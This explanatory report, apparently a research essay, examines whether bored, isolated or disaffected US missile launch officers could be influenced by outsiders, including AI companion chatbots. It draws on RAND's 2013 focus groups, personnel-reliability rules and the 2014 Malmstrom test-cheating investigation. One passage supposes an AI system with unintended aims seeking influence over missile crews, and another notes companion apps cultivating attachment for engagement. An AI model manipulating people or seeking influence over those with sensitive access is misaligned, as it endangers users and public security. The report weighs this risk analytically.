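# Are Bored, Isolated and Disaffected Missile Crews Open to Outside Influence?

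## Missile launch duty and the stages of outside influence

A launch officer, or missileer, is a US Air Force officer who monitors land-based nuclear missiles from an underground control room and would launch them on a valid order from the president. Most are in their twenties. They work in pairs beneath farmland and prairie in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2014 that about 90 of them start a shift every day.

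Surveys and investigations from 2013 and 2014 found many missile launch officers burned out, bored and distrustful of their leaders. Officers in this state may also be easier for an outsider to influence, which would make low morale a security problem. The influence could come from a new friend who hides who they work for, or from an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support and that answers at any hour. The Air Force has long worried about insider threats, meaning harm from people who already have access. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), the manual on who may work with nuclear weapons, presents screening and continuous evaluation as protection against them.

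No study has tested whether boredom, isolation and disaffection make missile crews open to outside influence. Researchers have measured how the crews felt about their work, and others have measured how isolation or a chatbot affects quite different people. Any answer has to be inferred from these two kinds of research, and how sound that inference is depends a lot on what the job is like from day to day.

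### One alert in 2013

The fullest public description comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that the Air Force asked to look into stress among its missile personnel. Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*, set out the routine as it stood in early 2013. (20th Air Force is the organization that runs the three US missile bases.)

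The day started on base at about 7 a.m. with a planning session, where crews heard about the weather, possible threats and any maintenance due on their missiles. A second briefing followed for everyone leaving that day. The crews then drove for 30 minutes to three hours in mild weather, on roads that often carry more farm machinery than cars. Snow could make the trip much longer.

The two officers arrived at a missile alert facility, a fenced building that looks much like a farmhouse. Guards cleared them, and they took an elevator down to relieve the crew below. They then closed the blast doors of the launch control center, which crews call the capsule, and began a 24-hour shift, called an alert. Underground cables connected each capsule to ten missiles in silos miles away.

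The capsule had one twin-sized bunk, and only one officer could sleep at a time. Many tasks needed both officers awake, so an alarm in the early morning could get the sleeper up too. Some officers, such as a crew commander working with a trainee, did not sleep at all. If a storm delayed the relief crew, the shift continued until that crew arrived.

After an alert, crews drove back and did paperwork. Briefings and travel turned a 24-hour alert into about 32 hours, and mandatory rest followed. Hardison and colleagues put the whole cycle at about 48 hours. Officers without special duties stood eight alerts a month, which took up about sixteen days. They had to fit classroom sessions, a test and a simulator run into the remaining days. In early 2014, when the Air Force was short of crews after a cheating scandal at Malmstrom, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the load would rise to ten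 alerts a month.

Accounts differ on how much work crews have to do underground. The Center for Public Integrity described a post that demands extreme vigilance but involves "virtually no activity." Hardison and colleagues wrote that unplanned tasks came up often enough to cut into sleep. Jean (2025), in *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker*, reported alarms at all hours, with only a thin curtain between the console and the officer trying to rest. These accounts can be reconciled, since monotonous work can still keep waking people up. In his history *Missileer*, Chapman (2017), an Air Force officer who had stood 189 days of alert, calls the combination of inaction and constant readiness a "fundamental frustration" of the job since the 1950s.

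### The schedule since 2020

For decades crews followed a three-day pattern: a day on alert, a day that included the trip home, and a day off. Crews could still have training or meetings on their day off, a squadron commander explained in *Malmstrom first to launch missile squadron deployments to missile complex* (Day). The pattern changed in 2020 because of COVID-19, when Malmstrom kept people in the field for 14 days at a stretch to match the virus's incubation period. That August, it began sending out whole squadrons for seven days at a time.

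*ICBM Operations*, written in about 2021 by Mack, a squadron commander at F. E. Warren, describes a three-week cycle for crews. Four officers live at each site for a week, working in two pairs that swap places every 24 hours. They then have two weeks at home for simulator sessions, classes, medical appointments and any leave. Martin's *ICBM Deployments* reports the same cycle at Minot. Most officers there liked being able to plan months ahead, though a full week away was hard on those with children.

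Those are the latest detailed accounts of the launch officers' rotation, but later sources suggest it has continued. Caldwell's May 2026 Air Force article, *Inside the Capsule*, still describes a 24-hour alert, and a photo caption from February 2025 in We Are The Mighty's *Today Is Not the Day* describes guards at F. E. Warren going out for a week at a time.

Alternating days over a week means three or four alerts in each three-week cycle, or about five a month. That is consistent with the more than 300 alerts in five years that one lieutenant described to Jean in 2025. The new schedule has also moved some of an officer's field time from the capsule to the surface. Launch officers used to pass through the building above on the way to and from the elevator, but now they live there for roughly half of each week in the field, with time to exercise or study.

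### Isolation underground, upstairs and at home

The three bases are Malmstrom, beside Great Falls, Montana; Minot, in North Dakota; and F. E. Warren, on the edge of Cheyenne, Wyoming. In 2013 the nearby towns each had between about 42,000 and 59,000 people. Many personnel prefer F. E. Warren because Denver is 90 minutes away by car. Minot is the hardest posting. Hardison and colleagues report that Minneapolis, the closest city, is an eight-hour drive away. Snow stays on the ground for months, and in winter even the ten-mile drive between town and base can be too much.

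An officer's isolation depends on where the officer is. In the capsule, an officer has contact only with one colleague and through the official lines, but this lasts a day. The Department of Defense's *Underground Missile Dwellers* describes an officer's alert at F. E. Warren in October 2018. When he came back up, he had a message that his sister had had a son. An officer at Malmstrom told Caldwell almost the same story in 2026, about a niece.

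The building above has plenty of people in it, but none from outside work. It sleeps about 20 and has a gym, a pool table and televisions. Guards work 12-hour shifts there, a cook makes meals to order, and a facility manager looks after the place. The manager is also the first responder in a fire or medical emergency, according to a 2025 report by DVIDS, the military's media service. Some of these sites are more than 140 miles from the base.

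At home, an officer has free evenings and an ordinary house, but old friends and relatives may be a long flight away, and a spouse may struggle to find a job. Many of the airmen and spouses who spoke to Hardison and colleagues disliked the remoteness of the bases and the time in the field, which they compared to deployment.

### Which devices go where

Caldwell lists phones, personal computers and any unauthorized technology as forbidden in the capsule. Jean, who toured a capsule with other reporters, heard that nothing capable of sending a signal may go underground, including things people forget are electronic. Her guide had once almost worn his Bluetooth sneakers. The rules require confiscation even when someone brings in a device by mistake, and investigators search its contents.

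Crews have some online access. Hernandez (2012), in *Improving missile assets*, described a fiber-optic link at Minot that let officers in the capsule log in to government computers with their military identity cards. The link's uses included military courses, graduate degrees and routine reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linking the Airmen in the Hole*. The Center for Public Integrity found that crews could also watch television, read and study.

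Personal phones work upstairs. In 2014 the Air Force put Wi-Fi in the unclassified part of all 45 missile alert facilities for "morale and recreational purposes." Dickey reports in *AFGSC launches MAF Wi-Fi* that this was the commander's top quality-of-life priority. Security specialists tried for about a week to get into the Air Force's own network from the new Wi-Fi and failed each time. Officers have the same phones and apps at home as anyone else.

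Under the rules, an officer would not be alone underground confiding in a chatbot through the night. A conversation with a stranger or a companion app would almost always take place off duty, either at home or on a rest day upstairs from the capsule. Time in the capsule could still matter if the officer comes up tired and behind on the news.

### Reliability screening and the second officer

The Personnel Reliability Program, or PRP, is the screening and continuous monitoring that decides whether a person may work with nuclear weapons. To enter it, a launch officer needs a security clearance, a check of personnel and medical records and an interview. After that, under the Department of the Air Force's manual, the monitoring relies on several people at once:

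- The officer must report anything that could harm his or her own reliability. That includes medical and mental health treatment that may affect it, on base or off, and telehealth counts.
- Officers must also report colleagues whose behavior or circumstances look worrying, and supervisors must watch the people under them.
- Medical staff decide what in a health record bears on reliability. If a doctor prescribes a sedating or psychoactive drug that could cloud judgment, the commander hears of it immediately.

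The commander or another certifying official makes the decision. Suspension takes an officer off nuclear duty without starting to remove the certification. Decertification removes it and requires a second official's approval. Hardison and colleagues wrote that in 2013 a visit to a local emergency room meant automatic suspension until a flight surgeon had reviewed the case. A suspension might last hours or weeks.

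None of this is formally punishment, but it may feel like it to the person concerned, who has limited means of contesting the outcome. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) notes that the Army and Navy let people answer a decertification with a written rebuttal, while Air Force personnel may only ask a higher authority to reconsider. RAND heard of people who avoided the process altogether. The program also depends on officers recognizing their own problems. Its list of concerns includes poor attitude and any concealment that leaves a person open to coercion. Any officer would see that a blackmail attempt counts, but it is much less clear whether a nightly chat with a companion app does, and the officer has to decide that alone, at least at first.

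Holders of a security clearance have a separate duty to report foreign contacts. Since 2017, a government-wide rule, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, has required them to report contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, as well as continuing ties to foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. The rule took effect before AI companions had a mass market. It concerns people and organizations and does not obviously cover software.

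Every capsule must always have two officers in it, and both must act together on an order they have authenticated to launch a missile. When the Air Force demonstrated the sequence to journalists in California in early 2025, the crew worked through a long checklist and confirmed each action aloud, as the Albuquerque Journal's *ICBM test a work of human as well as technical coordination* described. Anyone who won over one officer would still face the second, who has a duty to report the first. An officer who talks too freely about work, or stops doing it carefully, is therefore a more realistic concern than a rogue launch.

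### Five conditions that are easy to confuse

"Bored, isolated and disaffected" runs together several states of mind, and one of the words does not describe a state of mind at all.

Boredom is wanting something engaging to do and not finding it in the task at hand. Isolation is having few people nearby or few ways to reach them, while loneliness is the painful feeling of having less companionship than one wants. Burnout means feeling exhausted, cynical and ineffective at work. RAND counted people as burned out if their answers averaged 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 7. A grievance is a person's belief that their organization has treated them unfairly.

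An officer can have any of these without the others. Two friends on alert together are isolated but may be enjoying themselves. A married captain in Cheyenne may be lonely despite being surrounded by neighbors. Burnout often comes from having too much to do, so a burned-out officer may not be bored. A well-rested, sociable officer may carry a grievance for years after losing a promotion to someone less able.

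Boredom, loneliness, grievance and burnout might each make crews open to outside influence in a different way. A bored person may try a new app for the novelty and drop it within a week. A lonely person seems more likely to value the conversation itself. Someone with a grievance has a reason to believe an outsider who criticizes the Air Force, and perhaps a reason to act. Burnout could make people more open to influence because they want comfort, or less open because they have no energy for anyone new. These mechanisms are guesses, but they show why a high burnout score is weak evidence that a crew is lonely, and even weaker evidence that it is disloyal.

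### From contact to action against duty

Receptivity, as used here, is how readily a person passes through five stages of influence:

1. **Contact.** The officer replies to the outsider and keeps replying.
2. **Attachment.** The officer values the exchange and would miss it.
3. **Changed belief.** The outsider shifts what the officer thinks, about the Air Force or the mission or something else of consequence.
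4. **Disclosure.** The officer reveals something that duty requires keeping private.
5. **Action against duty.** The officer does something, or leaves something undone, in breach of an obligation.

Suppose a lieutenant at Minot downloads a companion app in February, after a week in the field. He talks to it most evenings about hockey, his wife's search for work and a book he is reading. By April he looks forward to these conversations and feels a little foolish about that. He has told the app nothing about his job except that he works for the government, and his opinion of his commander has not changed. In June friends from his last posting move to town. He starts using the app less, and in August he cancels the subscription. He reached the stage of attachment but went no further. A survey of app users would have counted him as a heavy user, though he did nothing to harm security.

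Most people may well be like him. If half the officers at each stage went on to the next (a made-up figure, and probably too high for the later stages), about six of every 100 in contact with an outsider would eventually act against their duty. Nobody knows the real proportions. The example only shows that findings about contact or attachment are a poor guide to how many officers would act against their duty.

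Not everyone goes through the stages in order. A tired officer complaining about a bad shift might let slip a detail he shouldn't share outside work, without having changed his mind about anything. Someone with an old grievance might not need to form an attachment. Each section below lists the stages its evidence relates to.

### Who would be doing the influencing

The risk also depends on who or what the officer is talking to. The most common case by far is a commercial product. A company that sells an AI companion has a motive to encourage contact and attachment, so that people keep using it and paying for it. The company has no particular interest in missiles, so harm would be a side effect, for instance if an officer neglected sleep or typed something sensitive into a system that stores what users write.

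A human adversary who uses AI wants to reach the later stages. A foreign intelligence service builds attachment to get disclosure or action, as it did when its officers did all the talking themselves. AI could let those officers hold many more conversations at once and in better English, but people would still set the aims and make the mistakes that expose such operations.

The last possibility is an AI system pursuing aims that neither its maker nor its user intended. Such a system might seek influence over people with access to important things, including missile crews. Showing that this was happening would require evidence about the system's aims, which a study of how users feel about their chatbots cannot provide. Such a study can show how attached people become to software and how far it changes their minds. Those findings bear directly on the commercial case, but only indirectly on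 spies or AI systems with their own aims.

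## What surveys and focus groups found in the missile force

The best-known evidence about missile crews' state of mind comes from one small study. In November 2012 Maj. Gen. Michael Carey, then head of 20th Air Force, asked the Air Force's chief of staff for help with misconduct and signs of stress among his people. The chief of staff gave RAND 90 days to look into it, and RAND did the work between December 2012 and February 2013. The Associated Press later obtained a draft. The AP's story, which CBS News ran in November 2013 as *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*, reported that launch officers were suffering from "burnout."

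The findings describe a state of mind that comes before all five stages of influence, so they can at most suggest who might welcome contact with an outsider.

### Thirty groups in ninety days

Hardison and colleagues held ten discussion groups at each of the three missile bases because they had no time for a full survey, which would have taken months to design and approve. Launch officers, guards, maintainers, cooks, facility managers, squadron-level leaders and spouses met in separate groups so that people could speak without their bosses in the room. The groups included 127 people, 112 of them in uniform.

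Only 13 of the people RAND heard from were launch officers, an average of four or five per base. All were captains or lieutenants with at least a year in the missile field. Keeping 90 officers on duty every day takes well over 300 when each serves eight alerts a month, so RAND heard from at most one in 25.

All participants were volunteers who signed up directly with the researchers after supervisors passed on an invitation written by RAND. RAND never told leaders who had attended. At F. E. Warren, the invitation went out only one day ahead. Hardison and colleagues concede that perhaps only unhappy people chose to come.

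Each session lasted about 90 minutes. People first wrote answers to open questions, such as what they worried about most at work, and then talked as a group. After that they rated a long list of statements on paper and talked again. RAND used written answers to get each person's own view before others could sway it. That worked for the open questions, but people gave their ratings, including those for burnout, after hearing one another's complaints, which may have pushed some scores up.

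For burnout RAND used a ten-item scale that the psychologist Malach-Pines published in 2005. People rate how often their work makes them feel each of these, from 1 (never) to 7 (always):

- tired
- disappointed with people
- hopeless
- trapped
- helpless
- depressed
- physically weak or sickly
- worthless, or like a failure
- unable to sleep well
- "I've had it"

The score is the average of the ten, and RAND's cutoff of 4 corresponds to "sometimes."

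### What the thirteen launch officers reported

The launch officers averaged 4.4 for burnout, tied with junior guards and cooks for the highest score. They also rated their job stress at 5.8 out of 7, higher than any other group. The table compares some of their answers with those of three other groups who work in the missile fields. The first two rows use the 7-point scales, and the rest run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

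| Average rating | Launch officers (13) | Junior guards (20) | Guard force lieutenants (11) | Cooks (5 or 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Job stress | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| "I enjoy my job" | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Often really bored on the job | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Often overwhelmed on the job | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| "My job is important" | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
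| It would be bad to tell my supervisor what bothers me | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

An average of 4.4 is not far above the cutoff, and 13 people are too few to estimate the average for all launch officers precisely. RAND did not publish how much individual scores varied. If they varied by about 1.2 points around the average, which is a guess, the true average for all launch officers could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 to 5.1, even if the 13 had been a random sample.

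Lack of sleep could also account for part of the burnout score. Launch officers agreed that they didn't get enough sleep at the missile alert facility (4.2 out of 5) and that sleeping was hard on their days off (3.7). Two of the ten burnout items concern tiredness and sleep. If the officers averaged 6 on those two, they would average 4 on the other eight, such as feeling hopeless or trapped, which would still barely count as burnout. Better rest might lower the burnout score even if their feelings about the Air Force didn't change.

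The guard force lieutenants are a more telling comparison because they were also junior officers, posted to the same bases with the same winters and long drives. They averaged 2.7 for burnout and 4.1 for enjoying the job. A gap that wide between them and the launch officers is unlikely to be chance, even in groups this small. Living far from a city therefore can't be enough to burn people out. Something about the launch officers' work, or how their leaders ran it, must have made much of the difference.

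Burnout and boredom did not always go together. The cooks were as burned out as the junior guards but hardly bored, because they had too much to do. The junior guards were bored, and they matched the familiar picture of the desperately bored missileer better than the launch officers did. Launch officers scored a little above the midpoint for both boredom and feeling overwhelmed, which fits a job that combines long quiet stretches with alarms at four in the morning.

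Launch officers also seemed unsure what the job was worth. They rated "my job is important" only 3.3, yet agreed almost unanimously (4.8) that other people in the Air Force didn't understand the importance of their work. Andrew Neal, a former launch officer at F. E. Warren, gave the Associated Press a possible explanation. He and his peers accepted that nuclear weapons mattered, CBS News reported, but considered full-scale nuclear war so unlikely that they did not see the mission as critical. Someone who feels this way might be open to an outsider who takes an interest in the work, but might equally be indifferent to one who argues that it is wicked or vital.

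Before any discussion, they wrote comments that were mostly about how the place was run. Twelve of the 13 raised leadership or organizational culture, and 11 raised staff shortages. Five complained about life in the region, and only two about being away from home. When RAND later asked directly about having to live near the base, they were more bothered by it than any other group in uniform.

Five of the 13 also wrote something good about their coworkers, a higher share than in any other uniformed group, though four complained about them. These comments are the study's closest evidence on companionship, and they give little sign that the respondents had nobody to talk to.

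Hardison and colleagues suggested rotating the cooks at missile alert facilities back to base more often to "reduce loneliness." Each facility has just one cook, often in his or her first years of service, while the guards come in groups and stick together. The researchers heard that cooks felt like outsiders. The researchers made no such suggestion for launch officers, who always have a colleague at the next console.

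### The complaint that leaders do not listen

In nearly every group, people told RAND that leaders, from their own supervisor to the top of the Air Force, ignored or misunderstood their concerns. The researchers had not expected this and had written no questions about it, so there is no score for feeling unheard. The closest measure is in the last row of the table, where launch officers rated the danger of telling a supervisor what bothered them at 4.4 out of 5, a full point above the next group.

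Some people told Hardison and colleagues that when a senior leader asked for opinions, others in the chain of command pressed them to keep quiet. "Our leadership is there so we never feel comfortable," one wrote. Others said that somebody always blocked changes partway through, or that the changes made things worse. On one day of the fieldwork, a base had stopped normal work because of a suicide attempt the night before. The pause was meant to relieve stress, but participants pointed out that people had to come in on their day off for it.

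The complaint had a basis in fact. In 2009, at 20th Air Force's request, the Air Force Manpower Agency surveyed the missile force about what made people stay or leave. People named the PRP, time off that could be taken away, a heavy workload, poor vehicles and equipment, run-down bases and being stuck in the same job. Air Force personnel staff then proposed several remedies, including a medal and extra pay, which would have been $150 a month for most missile jobs. In the years that followed, the Air Force changed some assignment rules but adopted none of the other proposals. In 2013 people told RAND about much the same problems, and some remarked that this was just one more study in a long line.

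When missile crews said in 2013 that nobody listened, they were at least partly right. A well-founded grievance is harder to talk someone out of, and it gives an outsider seeking influence something true to agree with.

### Fear of mistakes and fear of the doctor

Launch officers agreed strongly (4.5 out of 5) that they had to be perfect on the job. Most other groups felt much the same, including some that enjoyed their work, so the pressure alone doesn't explain the launch officers' low spirits. But it did affect how people behaved. Hardison and colleagues heard that many came to work afraid of being blamed for something outside their control, and that the only way to get noticed was to do something wrong. "We just don't want to get in trouble," one participant said. People also saw colleagues who misbehaved get moved to other bases, where many of the hard workers wanted to go.

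The researchers thought the demand for perfection was unrealistic and unhealthy. They noted that the Air Force already plans for mistakes, with checklists and a second officer in every capsule. But Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel told nuclear forces in November 2013 that "perfection must be the standard," CBS News reported. Hardison said in the same story that even top performers feared a single mistake would end their careers.

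This fear may matter more after contact with an outsider than before it. An officer might realize that an online friend has begun asking odd questions, or that he has typed something into an app that he shouldn't have. Security then depends on him reporting it promptly, but if he expects punishment for every slip, he has a reason to wait. RAND did not study that situation, but it found people hiding other kinds of problems.

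Some participants put off medical care because a visit could lead to a suspension under the PRP. One man who needed marriage counseling was ashamed to have to tell his commander. Another described a coworker who had ignored abdominal pain for a long time and turned out to have a life-threatening condition. One participant believed that anyone who sought mental health care was finished.

There were several reasons for this. A suspended person's shift falls to a colleague, who may lose a day off. Some units gave suspended people unpleasant jobs such as cleaning bathrooms, alongside people being punished for drunk driving, so coworkers might assume the suspended people had done something similar. Units did this partly because some people were faking problems to get out of work. Participants still insisted that nobody was turning up unfit for duty.

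It is unclear how common this was among launch officers, since only two of the 13 mentioned the PRP in their written comments. But it may be the best reason in the study to think that some of them would try an AI companion. An officer who is low or sleeping badly may believe that talking to a counselor could take him off duty, while a chatbot does not report to his commander. That would explain why he starts talking to it, but it does not show how attached he would become or whether he would discuss his work.

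### Would people who feel unheard confide in an outsider?

It seems natural to think that people whose supervisors won't listen will open up to whoever does, and the missile crews seemed to do so with RAND. Within 90 minutes they were telling strangers about their marriages and their health, and criticizing their commanders. Some of them told Hardison and colleagues that they had not been honest in the Air Force's own surveys. They evidently found it easier to talk to someone with no power over their careers, and a chatbot or a stranger online has no such power either.

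But RAND was an outsider with official sponsorship. The invitation named General Carey as the sponsor and stated that taking part was voluntary, that the researchers would not record names, and that the topic was working conditions. Nobody had to break a rule or keep a secret to attend. A foreign agent offers none of this, and an officer who met one would have a duty to report the contact.

Participants also seem to have talked to RAND in order to reach their leaders. One doubted that anything would change but was glad that Carey wanted to know. This person had not given up on getting the Air Force to listen. Someone who had given up might be more open to an outsider, but might also see no point in coming to a discussion group, in which case RAND would not have met them.

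Participants also said that they had learned to keep quiet when asked for their opinions. This further complicates the inference, because they may talk more freely elsewhere or they may come to say little to anyone. And an officer who wants to complain about the squadron already has a good listener in the capsule, a crewmate who knows everyone involved.

In May 2013, one person went outside official channels and told the Associated Press that the study existed, arguing that the public should see it. CBS News does not say whether this person served in the missile force. If they did, this would be a case of frustration leading to disclosure, with no sign of any attachment. The person also told the press about morale in the hope of getting something fixed, which is very different from giving secrets to an adversary.

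The RAND sessions therefore show that missile crews would talk candidly to an outsider their commander had approved about things they were free to discuss. Concluding that they would be as candid with other outsiders requires different evidence.

### Misconduct in the wider force

Carey had asked for help because his force had more disciplinary trouble than the rest of the Air Force. CBS News reported that the missile force had 129 percent more courts-martial per person than the Air Force as a whole in 2011, and 145 percent more in 2012. Its rate of lesser punishments was 29 percent higher in 2011 and 23 percent higher in 2012. Reported spousal abuse in the missile force peaked in 2010 at 21 cases per 1,000 people, about twice the Air Force rate of 10.3, and fell to 12.4 in 2012.

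These figures cover everyone at the missile bases, not just launch officers. The Center for Public Integrity described the doubled court-martial rate as one "among missileers," but most of the people counted were guards, maintainers and other staff. The numbers for Minot also include its bomber personnel. Nobody published a separate rate for launch officers.

Hardison and colleagues offered several explanations besides stress. The missile force had many people in their first years of service, and younger people get into more trouble everywhere. Its commanders may also have punished conduct that other commanders would have let pass. A high rate of reported sexual assault might even mean that a base had made it safe to report assaults. Courts-martial are also so rare that one case can noticeably change the rate. No base had more than about eight per 1,000 people in a year, or some 25 at a base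 the size of Malmstrom. A single bust of a ring dealing in synthetic cannabis accounted for part of the rise.

The researchers had time to pursue only the explanation of stress and bad morale, so they could not tell how much the other explanations contributed. But they added that even an average rate would be a bad sign, because many of these people had passed the PRP's screening for reliability and should have had lower rates than similar people elsewhere.

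Their review of research on ordinary workplaces comes closest to covering the stage at which people act against their duty. It found that people who feel unfairly treated sometimes steal, damage property or do their jobs badly on purpose, partly to get even. They don't need an outsider's encouragement. If grievance among missile crews did lead to harm, it might well take this form, and watching for suspicious friendships would not detect it.

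### What larger surveys add

The Air Force responded to the RAND study by citing two larger surveys with more favorable results, one with more than 3,500 participants and the other with more than 7,000. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout*, a spokesman, Lt. Col. John Sheets, called the RAND study useful but said morale at the missile bases was "comparable to the Air Force average." Gen. Mark Welsh, the chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the force had been completely effective every day since it began. That may be so, but he was describing performance, which tired, resentful people can sustain for years.

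The Air Force's objection to the sample size was fair, and Hardison herself told the Associated Press that a larger sample was needed to confirm the findings. But a large survey can also mislead, because it averages launch officers together with people who never go to the missile field. However many people respond, it also fails if they don't answer honestly, and some of RAND's participants admitted that they hadn't. Hardison and colleagues also read the recent Air Force results less favorably than Sheets did, noting that some aspects of morale were below the Air Force average. The two kinds of evidence probably err in opposite directions, since RAND may have drawn the unhappiest people and the official surveys may have drawn polite answers. Morale was most likely somewhere between the two pictures, and perhaps nearer to RAND's for those who stood alerts.

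An older survey seems at first to support RAND. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, surveyed more than 8,000 people in nuclear weapons work. The Center for Public Integrity reported that only 37 percent of those in the Air Force wanted to stay until they retired, compared with 62 percent in the Navy and 83 percent in the Army.

The comparison between the services is less reliable than it looks, because nearly 1,700 people responded from the Air Force but only 142 from the Navy and 54 from the Army. Submarine crews at sea could not take part. The Air Force group was also by far the youngest. Across the whole survey, 28 percent of people aged 30 or under planned to stay until retirement, compared with 87 percent of those over 50, so age alone could explain much of the gap between the services. The published results also did not separate launch officers from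 the Air Force's other nuclear personnel. Not wanting to do a job for life is mild discontent, and even in the Air Force, 71 percent would have recommended their organization as a good place to work.

In the same survey, respondents used a 10-point scale to rate how much various things mattered to them and how well their organization provided them. Among Air Force respondents aged 30 or under, the rating for how well they were treated with respect was 3 points lower than the rating for its importance. The gap was slightly larger among young Navy respondents. Young people in uniform may often feel disregarded, whether or not they work near missiles.

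Christopher Ewing, who had served at Minot, surveyed 99 launch officers there for a doctoral dissertation he finished in 2010. According to CBS News, 71 had not chosen the assignment, which suggests that many officers began the job with a reason to resent it. The sample is much better than RAND's 13, though it came from one base.

Participants who resented the job were not necessarily hostile to the Air Force. Hardison and colleagues end by stressing that people had complained because RAND asked them to. They found a strong work ethic, and the "overwhelming majority" of participants seemed to care about the mission and one another. The researchers did not measure loyalty, so this was only their impression, but after hours of listening to complaints they did not think they had met people who were ready to betray anyone.

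### Loneliness and trust went unmeasured

None of these surveys measured loneliness among launch officers. RAND came close by asking how often people could not talk about their job with friends and family because the work was classified, and how much that bothered them. The question is relevant because an officer who can't tell his wife about his day might miss having someone to tell, but RAND did not publish the answers.

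Hardison and colleagues recommended a larger survey, repeated over time, to check their findings. They wanted comparison groups from other remote bases and from bases near big cities, which would have helped separate the effects of isolation from those of the job. Their list of possible questionnaires covers depression, sleep, support from family and coworkers, fairness at work and many other topics, but it doesn't include a loneliness scale or anything on trust in people outside the Air Force.

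Receptivity would be even harder to measure. A researcher could ask launch officers whom they talk to when something goes wrong, how often they turn to strangers or software, and whether an online acquaintance has ever changed their mind about their work. But these officers thought it dangerous to tell a supervisor that the job bothered them, so they would have to trust the researcher a great deal before admitting to any of that.

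## What the Malmstrom cheating investigation found

Investigators in the next inquiry into launch officers had some of the officers' phones, so they did not have to rely entirely on what the officers would admit. Messages on the phones led to the largest cheating case that Air Force leaders knew of in the missile force. The case added evidence of some officers' conduct to the surveys' record of how officers felt about their work.

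### From a drug inquiry to a hundred names

In August 2013 the Air Force's criminal investigators began looking into two young officers they suspected of dealing drugs. The two worked at Edwards Air Force Base in California and had exchanged messages about illegal drug use with 11 officers at other bases, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Center for Public Integrity learned that three of the 11 were launch officers, two at Malmstrom and one at F. E. Warren.

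In January 2014, investigators found answers to a monthly test on a Malmstrom officer's phone. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James and Gen. Welsh, the chief of staff, announced the discovery on January 15 in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Press Briefing on the Status of Air Force Investigations* (2014). One officer had sent answers to 16 others. Commanders then approached every launch officer at the base, and 17 more admitted they had at least known about the sharing. In total, 34 of about 190 launch officers were involved or had known, and none had told their leaders.

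On January 27, Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, which oversaw 20th Air Force, ordered a wider investigation. He chose Lt. Gen. James Holmes, a former fighter pilot from the Air Force's training command, to lead it. Holmes's team visited all three missile bases and Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where new launch officers train, and finished a 268-page report in a month.

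The number of officers under suspicion kept rising. It had reached 92 by January 30, when James and Wilson briefed the press (U.S. Department of Defense, *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room by Secretary James*, 2014), and 100 by March 27, when the Air Force released Holmes's report. Officials had first dated the cheating to August and September 2013, but messages on the phones went back to November 2011.

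The published totals differ because cases moved between the criminal investigators and the commanders, and writers left out different groups. Wilson gave most of the figures on March 27, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) gave the number facing discipline. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force lieutenant colonel that draws heavily on Holmes's report, used another total.

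| Total | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| 98 | Everyone under suspicion when Holmes was writing |
| 88 | Officers whose cases the criminal investigators passed to Holmes, keeping the other 10 |
| 79 | Officers among the 88 whom the evidence implicated; Holmes cleared the other nine |
| 89 | Apparently the 79 plus the 10 whose cases the criminal investigators kept |
| 100 | Everyone under suspicion by March 27 |
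| 91 | The 100 minus the nine whom Holmes cleared |
| 82 | The 91 minus nine whose cases the criminal investigators still had |

Wilson also gave 91 as the number of officers whose cases the commanders were handling. That group included the nine officers Holmes had cleared but not the nine whose cases were still with the criminal investigators, so the two figures match by coincidence.

Ninety-one officers would be nearly half the launch officers at Malmstrom and almost a fifth of the 500 or so in the whole force. Not all of them cheated, since every total includes people who only knew about the cheating and kept quiet. In January, when the count stood at 92, Wilson thought about 40 had been directly involved. Some had cheated once and others many times.

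### Punishments and a retest

The Air Force removed nine mid-level leaders at Malmstrom. They included the commander of the operations group and his deputy, the commanders of all three missile squadrons, and the commander of the squadron that ran the tests. Col. Robert Stanley, who commanded the wing, resigned. Burns reported that he had been in line for promotion to general. Wilson said none of the nine had taken part in the cheating, but all had failed to supervise their crews properly. The Air Force let them stay in the service and did not punish any generals over the affair.

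Lowther (2015), who had been a member of Holmes's team, reported in *A year later* that sixteen launch officers had lost pay and received a reprimand, and that most of the rest had received milder administrative penalties. One had left the Air Force before it could act, and four cases were still open.

James's first concern had been whether the crews could still do their jobs. Within days of discovering the cheating, the Air Force retested them without notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that all but 21 of the 472 officers tested passed (95.6 percent), with an average score of about 95 percent. Wilson presented this as proof that the officers who cheated had not needed to cheat to pass.

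The retest was weaker proof than Wilson suggested, because the 34 officers the Air Force had already suspended did not take it. But about 58 more came under suspicion only later in January, so they were presumably still on duty and took the test with everyone else. Even if all 21 failures came from that group, most of its members would have passed, so Wilson was probably right about most of them.

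### Why officers who could pass still cheated

Every month launch officers took three tests of about 30 questions each, on handling codes, operating the missiles and responding to launch orders. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could get three questions wrong and still pass. But crews believed they had to score 100 percent. James heard at all three bases that commanders decided whom to promote mainly, or even only, by their scores.

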